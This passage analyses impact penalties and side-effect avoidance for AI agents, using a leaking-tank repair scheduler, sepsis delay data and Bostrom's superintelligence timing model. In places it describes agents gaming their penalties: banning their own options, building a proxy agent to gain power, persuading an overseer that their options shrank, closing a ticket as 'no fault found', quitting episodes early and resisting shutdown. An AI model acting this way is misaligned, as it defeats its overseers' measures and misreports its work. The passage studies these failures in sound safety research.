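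Rollouts have to be long enough to include the damage. Turner and colleagues compare the two courses of events at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 version adds up the differences at all later steps, but discounts them. With γ = 0.99, a permanent loss that begins 500 steps from now has a weight of less than 1%, so the penalty has the same problem with late harms as any discounted objective. Very long rollouts, however, also include the remote effects of trivial actions. Naiff and Goel observe that lifting a finger can change the weather and eventually who is born. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict such effects would be penalised heavily for every action, and might do nothing unless λ were very small.

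The penalty also depends on what the agent does during the rollout. If it does nothing after its first action, the penalty for jumping includes a fall, because the agent never prepares its landing. Repairs that take several days raise the same problem. If a crew has to cut the pipe one day and replace it the next, a rollout that stops the work after the first day shows the pipe left open. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent should follow its actual policy in the rollout.

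Even a perfect rollout gives the agent no reason to prevent damage it has already been penalised for. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' later paper, the agent must open the door of the house to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Suppose the broken vase counts as a deviation of 5, and the time spent closing the door lowers the agent's reward by 1.

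With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives a penalty of 5 for opening the door, because the vase would break if the agent did nothing more. The broken vase is then the default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty, while closing it brings the total to at least 6. With the inaction baseline, in which the agent never opened the door, the total penalty is 5 if the agent leaves it open and only 1 if the agent closes it. The stepwise baseline stops the agent from putting the rescued vase back on the belt, but for the same reason it also stops the agent from closing the door.

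A growing harm makes this failure worse. Suppose the repair crew has to open a drain, and the open drain harms the neighbours as much each day as the leaking tank would. The agent's penalty for opening the drain is 40 if it is calculated from a three-day rollout and 426 if it is calculated from a ten-day rollout. The longer rollout is more accurate and may lead the agent to choose a repair that doesn't require opening the drain. But if the agent does open the drain, it has no reason to close it under either penalty.

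An appendix to the longer version of *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) distinguishes the two cases by the purpose of the task. The purpose of the conveyor-belt task is to keep the vase from breaking, so the agent should not undo the rescue. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should close it again. The appendix proposes using the inaction baseline, which permits all offsetting, and designing the task reward to protect the wanted results. For example, the agent could earn a point for every step the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for rescuing it.

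Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to using a reward to prevent offsetting. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of staying in the rewarded state. Many tasks have no clear moment of completion. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its work has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest identifying which later events are consequences of reaching the goal and forbidding the agent from undoing those events but not others, though this requires a causal model of the environment.

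Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans several steps ahead and compares its plan with doing nothing for the same number of steps. The agent has a reason to close the door within that window, but once the window has passed, it has no reason to reverse old changes. Naiff and Goel think this may be desirable, because other people may have made decisions that rely on a change from long ago. The length of the window determines which delayed harms the penalty misses.

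### The leaking tank under each baseline

To apply these baselines to the tank, we define the deviation as the difference in the total harm the neighbours have suffered by day 10, and set λ to 1. The penalty in the first row is the neighbours' loss.

| Baseline and deviation | Penalty, repair on day 0 | Penalty, repair on day 7 | Penalty, repair on day 10 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 176 | 426 | day 7 |
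| Inaction, all changes count | 426 | 250 | 0 | day 10 |
| Inaction, only losses count | 0 | 0 | 0 | day 10 |
| Repair on day 7 as the default, only losses count | 0 | 0 | 250 | day 7 |

With the inaction baseline, the penalty either has no effect or gives the agent another reason to wait. An early repair prevents more harm, so it counts as a larger deviation. The stepwise baseline with rollouts to day 10 produces the same figures. If the agent could also refuse the job, a high enough λ would make it leave the tank leaking indefinitely.

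The starting-state baseline gives the right answer here because interference is the agent's job in this case. But it would also penalise the agent if the neighbours emptied their own well to water a garden, and the agent could reduce the penalty by stopping them. With this baseline, the designer also has to set λ. Values between about 0.80 and 1.04 lead to day 7. Moderate errors do little damage in this example. A λ of 0.75 leads to day 8 and a λ of 1.5 to day 5, and each raises the combined loss by only about 14. Lindner and colleagues describe cases where λ is harder to set, because a designer who lowers it step by step may go straight from a value that leaves the agent idle to one that makes it unsafe.

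The future-task reward fails for a similar reason. By default, the leak will pollute the well, so a future task such as drawing clean water from it is impossible. The "max" then removes that task from the sum whatever the agent does, and stopping the leak earns no reward. Krakovna and colleagues intend this, writing that a default course of action may have bad outcomes, but that the agent doesn't cause them, so they don't count as its side effects. This is reasonable for a robot crossing a restaurant but harder to defend for an agent that has accepted the repair job, and the formula treats the two alike. The filter that protects the customer's meal also removes the protection of the neighbours' well. Protecting both would require somebody to tell the agent that the leak is unwelcome, and the method was meant to avoid that kind of list.

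A badly chosen physical quantity can also make the penalty favour the more harmful option. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste beyond what an idle plant would release. It would prefer a reaction that releases a little poison to one that releases more oxygen. Changing λ doesn't help, because the agent leaves the plant idle at high values and may release the poison at low ones.

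Richens and colleagues' measure of counterfactual harm depends on a default action in the same way. Because it counts only losses, it never penalises the repair, but with inaction as the default it doesn't make the agent hurry either. The last row of the table uses a default of repair on day 7. Any λ above about 0.80 then makes the agent repair on day 7, and a very large λ doesn't make it start earlier, since an early repair causes no loss. This makes λ much easier to choose, but the designer must already know the right date.

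When outcomes involve chance, the two approaches can also differ in what they compare. A penalty on average outcomes would rate the two treatments in Richens and colleagues' medical example equally, whereas counterfactual harm distinguishes them by comparing each patient with the same patient untreated. The appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* calls for a comparison of this kind. In its example, a person sometimes walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not break the vase in the other nine cases, and should not get in the person's way in the tenth. This requires comparing the agent's conduct with what would have happened on that particular occasion, and the appendix identifies no clear way to do so outside a simulator.

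Lindner and colleagues favour averages because, in a chaotic environment, any single default course soon differs from the real one for reasons unrelated to the agent. An average is enough for choosing a repair date, since the agent needs only the neighbours' expected loss. A doctor choosing between the two treatments would need the individual comparison.

### Agents that restrict their own options

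Attainable utility depends on what the agent could do, so the agent can lower its penalty by changing its own abilities. Suppose one auxiliary reward concerns the neighbours' pump, and the scheduling agent's ability to control the pump is worth 2. To let the crew in, the agent must borrow a set of keys, which raises this value to 7, and then return them, which lowers it to 2 again. Each change adds 5 to the penalty, for a total of 10. If the agent first arranges a permanent ban on using the pump, the lost ability adds 2 and the keys add nothing, because they no longer give it any control over the pump. The ban therefore reduces the total penalty by 8, even though the agent never intended to use the pump.

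An agent that gives up something to restrict its later self in this way is time-inconsistent. The cause is different from the one in Akerlof's case, where the present counted for too much. Here the inconsistency arises because the penalty contains a maximum over the agent's own possible actions, as Qᵢ does. The blog post *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* finds that the stepwise baseline isn't responsible, even though it resets at every step. A penalty that depends only on the actual state and a baseline state is an ordinary reward, even if the baseline follows from the previous state, so the agent gains nothing by restricting its later actions.

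The post qualifies this by noting that a modeller can describe the ban either as a smaller set of actions or as a new state in which using the pump has no effect. Under the second description the agent is formally consistent, but it still seeks out the ban. One reader replied that the loophole depends on who computes the penalty. If somebody outside the agent computed it as though the agent were unrestricted, the ban would not lower the penalty. The reader warned that the agent might then try to convince that person that its options had really shrunk.

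Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole, in which an agent that must not gain power builds a second agent to gain it instead. The first agent's own abilities stay the same, so its penalty is small. Penalties for losing ability don't have this weakness, and neither does a direct penalty for the neighbours' loss. That loss is the same whatever the agent could have done and whoever acts for it, but the designer has to name the harm in order to penalise it directly.

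### Learning what to protect

Instead of fixing a baseline, a designer can let the agent learn what matters. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that begins with a range of possible objectives and later learns from a person which one is true. If the chance of learning it is p at each step, the agent's best policy until then is to maximise

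R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × E[V_R(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Here R̄ is the average of the possible rewards, and V_R(s) is the most the agent could earn from state s under reward R. E averages over the possible rewards. If the agent expects to learn the truth after seven days on average, p is one seventh.

This formula contains no default course of events. Turner and colleagues also give an equivalent form that subtracts the value attainable after doing nothing, which makes it resemble an impact penalty. But this form neither ignores gains nor penalises them, so the default only adds an amount that the agent cannot affect. A leak that spoils the water lowers V_R for every objective that involves the water, whether or not the agent caused the leak. Waiting can therefore count against the agent if the possible objectives include some that involve the water.

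For the tank, suppose there is a 50% chance that the true objective is the repair bill alone, and a 50% chance that it also includes the neighbours' loss. If the agent learns the answer on the morning of day 7, it has lost nothing by waiting, since neither objective calls for an earlier start. Its expected cost is the average of 826 and 500, or 663. As the leak grows, late information becomes more costly, and the expected cost rises to 669 if the agent learns the answer on day 8 and 685 if it learns on day 9. If the answer would come only on day 10, the agent does best to start on day 9 without it, at an expected cost of 710.

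Without the default, an agent whose objective accounts for a possible later task involving the sushi has an incentive to keep the sushi from the customer. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent whose objective includes preserving its own ability to pursue future goals may prevent people from correcting it.

They tested attainable utility preservation against this standard in two grid worlds, revealing the true objective after ten steps. Across 1,000 random objectives, the agent using this method did better than an ordinary agent in 78% of cases in the crate test, but in only 49% in the test with the pacing person. They don't know why the results differ. The tests were built around an objective that rewards reaching the goal and penalises the side effect. On that objective, the agent using the method did much better in both tests, as expected, since the method was designed to pass them.

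Lindner and colleagues describe another approach, by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, in which the agent learns a separate penalty for side effects and minimises it while staying close to the best policy for its task. Instead of choosing λ, the designer chooses how much task performance the agent may give up. If the owner accepts a bill up to 150 above the minimum of 500, an agent that has learned the neighbours' loss will start on day 7. With an allowance of 100 it starts on day 8, and with 500 on day 0. An owner may find it easier to state such an allowance than the value of the neighbours' water, but this doesn't settle how much of the allowance is worth using.

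An agent can also ask an overseer which features of its surroundings it may change. In Zhang, Durfee and Singh's method, as summarised by Lindner and colleagues, the agent chooses the most informative questions. Krakovna and colleagues object that such methods need a list of features to ask about, and they doubt that an agent can learn a general rule for avoiding side effects from a limited set of answers.

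Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent consult the designer when the impact penalty is high, instead of subtracting the penalty from the reward. This would correct one of the failures in the tank example. Under the inaction baseline, an early repair has a high penalty, so the agent would ask whether it may stop the leak, and the owner would presumably say yes. But waiting has a penalty of zero, so the agent would never ask whether it may let the leak run.

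## Estimating how fast a harm grows and whom it counts

Most of the methods so far require the leak's growth rate, and the scheduling agent has usually had the right one, 30% a day. In practice, the agent would have to estimate the rate, perhaps from one gauge reading and the record of other tanks.

### When the growth rate is wrong

Suppose the agent's objective includes the neighbours' full loss, but the agent assumes the wrong growth factor for the leak. The leak actually grows by a factor of 1.3 a day, and the agent picks the date that would be best if its assumed factor were correct.

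| Growth factor the agent assumes | Start day | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 926 |
| 1.2 | 9 | 870 |
| 1.3 | 7 | 826 |
| 1.4 | 5 | 840 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 862 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 890 |

An agent that assumes 1.2 starts two days late, and one that assumes 1.5 starts three days early, but neither mistake adds more than about 44 to the total. Near the best date, waiting another day saves about as much as it adds in harm.

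A low estimate does limited damage here only because the contractor's last slot ends the wait. Without a last slot, an agent that assumed 1.1 would wait until day 17. By then the bill would have fallen to 150, but the neighbours would have lost about 2,850. An agent that assumed 2.0 would still start on day 3. If nothing else limits the wait, it is safer to estimate too high than too low.

The first gauge reading matters as much as the growth factor. An agent with the right growth factor starts on day 9 if the gauge shows half the true harm on day 0, and on day 4 if it shows double.

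Suppose the agent knows only that the factor is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.5. Planning with the average factor, 1.3, is a mistake, as it was when the agent didn't know the leak's age. The harm on day 10 would be 26 from the slow leak and 577 from the fast one, an average of 301, whereas a leak with the average factor would do only 138. The best start is now day 6 instead of day 7, and starting a day earlier lowers the expected total from 858 to 842.

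The agent gains much more by finding out which leak it has. It would then wait until day 10 for the slow leak and start on day 4 for the fast one, for an average total of 770. One more gauge reading on day 1 would identify the leak, provided the gauge can distinguish a harm of 11 from a harm of 15. That reading is worth about 72, compared with 16 for averaging correctly.

### Measuring the cost of an hour's delay

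Emergency medicine has some of the largest data sets on how delay harms patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and in 2013 New York State began requiring hospitals to follow protocols for treating it. Within three hours, staff had to take blood cultures, measure lactate (a sign that organs are short of oxygen) and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals. Half the patients received all three within 1.3 hours, and 22.8% of all the patients died in hospital.

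Each further hour multiplied the odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) by 1.04 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.05). For a patient with a 22.8% risk, that adds about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 2 micromorts per second. Mortality was about 3 percentage points higher among patients whose care was complete at six hours than among those whose care was complete within the first hour.

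The figure of 1.04 multiplies the odds of death, which reflect all the harm so far, rather than the harm added per hour, so it isn't a growth factor like the leak's 1.3. Over six hours, the harm added each hour is nearly constant, so a fixed hourly penalty would fit these data well. Seymour and colleagues tested for a curve and found no significant evidence of one.

However, *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, a study at a single hospital, reports that the benefit of faster treatment shrinks as the delay approaches three hours, and that the risk of death rises more steeply after that. A constant penalty per hour of delay, fitted to these results, would be too high at first and too low later.

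The New York study measures time from when staff begin the protocol, which may be long after the infection took hold. *The relationship between sepsis bundle delay intervals and in-hospital mortality* separates the time staff take to recognise sepsis from the time they take to treat it, and notes that recognition accounts for most of the delay. Seymour and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated their analysis from arrival, but no hospital record gives the time of onset.

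### Why the sickest patients distort the curve

These delays are not random, because doctors hurry with patients who look close to death. These patients also die more often, which can hide the benefit of speed or even make speed look harmful. This is called confounding by indication.

Suppose delaying treatment always adds 5 percentage points to the risk of death. Severely ill patients die 40% of the time if treated early and 45% if treated late. For milder cases, the rates are 10% and 15%. If four fifths of the early group are severe cases but only one fifth of the late group are, then 34% of the early group and 21% of the late group die, so delay appears to save lives.

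Seymour and colleagues adjusted for age, shock, lactate and other illnesses, among other factors, but the records didn't include doctors' bedside impressions. They calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain their result only if it were at least twice as common among patients treated an hour later and multiplied the odds of death by more than 1.35. They found no significant link between mortality and the time taken to give intravenous fluids, but warned that this comparison is especially prone to confounding by indication and is no reason to give fluids late.

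Statistical adjustment also needs comparable patients in both groups. According to the single-hospital study, the sickest patients nearly always get antibiotics at once, so there are no similar patients who waited. Data on leaking tanks would have the same gap. If owners always repair the worst leaks immediately, nobody has a record of how much harm such a leak has done by day 10, and the agent has to guess in the cases where the guess matters most.

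The choice of patients can bias the result too. The New York analysis includes only patients who received all three items within 12 hours. It leaves out anyone who died before receiving them, which would tend to make long delays look safer than they are. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* argues that design errors sometimes explain more of the disagreement between observational studies and randomised trials than confounding does. One remedy is target trial emulation, in which researchers describe the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then select and analyse the records to match it. Fu (2023) cautions in *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* that this doesn't solve confounding, which researchers still have to measure and adjust for.

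Confounding can also exaggerate the benefit of speed, because a hospital that acts quickly may do other things well. *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality*, a study of children with sepsis, cites an analysis of a one-hour target in New York. Completing the whole set of treatments within an hour was associated with 41% lower odds of death. The reduction was 22% for antibiotics alone, and the uncertainty range included no benefit.

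Published estimates therefore vary widely. According to *Systematic Review on the Effects of Prompt Antibiotic Treatment on Survival*, a 2006 study by Kumar and colleagues found that mortality in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, rises by 7.6% for every hour without treatment, while several later studies found no link. If the 7.6% means percentage points, it is more than ten times the average effect in New York, though the New York patients were generally less ill. *Time to treatment and mortality for clinical sepsis subtypes* finds that faster treatment mainly benefits one group of patients, so an average rate would understate the harm of delay for them and overstate it for others. Delay probably does cause deaths. *Adverse effects of delayed antimicrobial treatment and surgical source control*, which uses data from a randomised trial that tested something else, also finds higher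 mortality after delay. But researchers still disagree about the size of the effect after studying many thousands of cases.

A tenfold error in estimating the harm on day 0 would ruin the tank agent's plan. If the agent estimated the harm at 1 instead of 10, it would wait until day 10, and the total would be 926. If it estimated the harm at 100, it would start at once, and the total would be 1000.

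### Charges for time that make an agent rush

Sepsis also shows the danger of acting too fast. A task force of the Infectious Diseases Society of America declined to support a guideline that called for antibiotics within one hour. According to the study of children with sepsis, the task force feared that an hour might be too little time to investigate properly and that patients would get antibiotics they didn't need.

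Designers of learning agents often penalize time for reasons unrelated to harm. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons, who compared two ways of rewarding an agent for reaching a goal. If the agent receives a reward of 1 only at the goal, the time it needs to learn can grow exponentially with the number of states. If it instead loses 1 at every step until it arrives, the time grows at most with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The penalty speeds up learning because it gives the agent information at every step, rather than only once the agent happens to find the goal.

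The danger comes from what happens when an episode ends. The charge stops, whether or not the agent has finished its task. If success is worth R and would take n more steps at a charge of c each, then finishing is worth

R − cn

and quitting is worth zero. With R = 10, c = 0.5 and 30 steps to go, finishing is worth −5, so an agent that can end the episode will quit.

Researchers have documented this in imitation learning, where an agent learns a reward from an expert's demonstrations. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, notes that many implementations wrongly give final states a value of zero. The agent then tends to end episodes early if the learned rewards are negative and prolong them if they are positive. The tests include two tiny environments in which the agent can move back and forth until time runs out or step into a final state. Every step earns +1 in the first and −1 in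 the second. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes early does well in the second and badly in the first, so a developer who used only the second would mistake the bias for skill.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that in larger tasks, agents with positive rewards never learned the tasks and always ran into the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could end in other ways, agents with negative rewards had shorter episodes but succeeded less often. Agents whose rewards could take either sign had slightly longer episodes because they completed the task.

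*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) considers a theoretical extreme, an ideal agent that knows its environment perfectly. It models the agent's death as a state that gives zero reward forever. Death is therefore the worst outcome if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they all lie between −1 and 0. The paper proves that an agent with negative rewards will take any action that leads to certain death.

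Closing the ticket is the scheduling agent's equivalent of death. Suppose the agent pays the repair bill and a daily charge for the leak, but both stop when it closes the ticket by marking the job "no fault found". Closing the ticket then costs it nothing, while the best repair costs it 826, and raising the charge makes closing the ticket more attractive. The charge has to continue until the leak stops, or the agent has to pay a final charge like the one for the pollutant left in the lake.

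These experiments measured early endings, not skipped checks, but the same arithmetic applies when deciding whether to run a check. Suppose the crew is on site on day 7 and could spend a day testing whether the liquid is flammable. There is a 5% chance that it is, and a fire would cost the neighbours 2,000, so the test is worth 100. Another day of leaking costs them 63, so the crew should test. If the designer had set the charge for delay at twice the true harm, the agent would value the day's delay at 126 and skip the test.

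The agent would also skip the test at the correct charge for delay if its objective left out the fire. Without a charge for delay, it would have had no reason to skip the test. Adding one external harm to an objective can therefore make another worse, even for the same neighbours, just as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot sacrifices whatever attributes its objective still omits.

### Whose losses count, and in what unit

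Even with a perfect estimate of every harm, a designer would still have to decide whose harm to include. The choice is hardest when delay and haste hurt different people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch AI that far exceeds human abilities, if the launch might kill everyone but might also let medicine end ageing. Safety research makes a later launch less risky, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime.

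Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves possible future people for later work. People now face a yearly risk of death m₀ of 1 in 40, which falls to m₁, 1 in 1,400, after a successful launch. A launch at time t kills everyone with probability p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The expected years of life for someone alive now are

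E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term covers the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero shows that it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is about 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. If safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is 69%, so with the same starting risk it is best to launch immediately. Waiting would reduce the risk too slowly to make up for the people who die in the meantime.

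*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then changes what the calculation counts. The table gives the best delay for an initial risk of 50%.

| What the calculation counts | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all weighted equally | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Years of life, discounted at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
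| The same, with life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same, with each extra year worth less than the last | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

When safety improves quickly, the choice of unit hardly affects the best launch date. When it improves slowly, a 3% discount rate moves that date from now to 29 years from now, because discounting reduces the value of the centuries of life a launch could bring. Doubling the assumed quality of life after launch cancels the delay. Nobody can measure how fast safety improves the way Seymour and colleagues measured the harm from an hour's delay, because there are no past launches to compare.

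In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once the finished system is available for study. With the same initial risk, the best pause at that stage ranges from 3.6 months to 4.1 years across eight scenarios. Bostrom also replaces the fixed launch date with a rule based on safety tests, under which the system launches sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The scheduling agent gained the same kind of advantage from the gauge reading on day 1.

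The best launch date differs even among living people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, so giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date earlier. The view that a life is complete at about seventy makes the best date later, because it gives more weight to the young, who have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people value years after seventy less mainly because of poor health, which a successful launch would cure.

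Bostrom notes that the risk in the model could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 50% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of half the population, even though the second outcome leaves survivors who can have descendants.

### The case for waiting much longer

Counting descendants is the main reason to accept a much longer delay to AI. *The standard case for delaying AI* sets out, and then criticises, the argument that extinction would prevent so many future lives that even a small reduction in its probability outweighs the illness and early deaths that delay causes now. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003, and acknowledges in his new paper that very long delays can be best if possible people count.

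We can add future people to the formula. *Why I reject the longtermist argument* uses a figure of 10²³ future lives, which is about 10¹³ for each person alive today. Suppose a successful launch secures all of these lives, at 80 years each, however late it comes. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to about 350. It is still about 91 years if each future life counts for only a billionth as much as a present one, so the best delay depends far more on whether future people count at all than on how much they count.

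The calculation assumes that safety keeps improving at the same rate for centuries and that nothing else threatens humanity. Bostrom cites a model by Binder in which waiting stops being worthwhile once the yearly danger from other causes matches the yearly proportional gain in safety. Under that rule, the delay would be shorter if safety researchers ran out of ideas.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom considers Bostrom's policy recommendations reckless. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to study living people first and leave future generations for later, even though Bostrom could reply that he only worked out what a person-affecting view implies. Haggstrom also thinks the calculation misrepresents living people, because most of them would probably refuse to accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for a life of a thousand years. He wants a solid majority of the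 world's population to consent before any launch, and criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

Defenders of the narrower count have several replies. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one points out that voters and governments give little weight to people not yet conceived, and not much to living foreigners. Another reply there treats the person-affecting view as one party in a "moral parliament", worth studying separately even if it shouldn't decide alone. *Why I reject the longtermist argument* questions whether future people would be lost at all. If AI systems replaced humanity, eight billion people would die, but the loss wouldn't necessarily be as great as that of 10²³ future lives. This reply depends on the AI systems' lives having value too.

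Haggstrom's point about consent seems the hardest to answer, because better estimates wouldn't affect it. Bostrom says that the models alone don't support any particular policy, but an agent given one of these formulas as its objective would act on it without that caveat. A designer who chooses the first row of the table has decided that future generations count for nothing, much as the White House memo on greenhouse gases told agencies to normally count only domestic effects.

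### A harm nobody has listed

The tank example includes the neighbours because somebody thought of them. Suppose the leak is also softening the ground under a nearby road, and nobody knows. Changing the growth rate or the weights won't make the agent account for this damage, because neither the objective nor the world model has a term for the road.

Impact penalties can catch some unlisted harms that the agent causes itself. Krakovna and colleagues tested this by scoring agents on the designer's true preferences, which the agents couldn't see. A penalty could add almost nothing in the test that rewards the agent for rescuing a vase from the conveyor belt, because an agent without one already achieved 0.98 on a scaled version of this hidden score. Under the inaction baselines, an unlisted harm that grows by itself, like the damage to the road, counts as part of the normal course of events.

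A designer might instead add a margin for whatever is missing. If the neighbours' known loss is probably only two thirds of the total harm, the agent could multiply it by 1.5, which moves the start from day 7 to day 5. But haste can also cause unlisted harms, such as the fire, which call for a later start. Without some idea of which kind of harm is missing, the designer can't tell whether the margin should be positive or negative.

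Acting on the source of the harm is often safer. Suppose a clamp costs 100 and holds the leak at its day-0 rate of 10 a day. The agent can then wait for the cheapest slot, for a total of 500 + 100 + 100 = 700, compared with 826 for the best plan without a clamp. The total no longer depends on the growth rate, so the agent doesn't need to estimate that rate. The clamp also slows the damage to the road, because the same leak causes it. It doesn't reduce harms from other sources, including any that the clamp itself might cause.

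People outside the project, such as the neighbours or the road authority, can also add a harm the designer missed if they can trigger a review of the objective. But they can do so only after they notice the damage. A crack in the road surface might be visible within a week. If the first visible sign is the collapse of the road, the review will come too late to prevent it.
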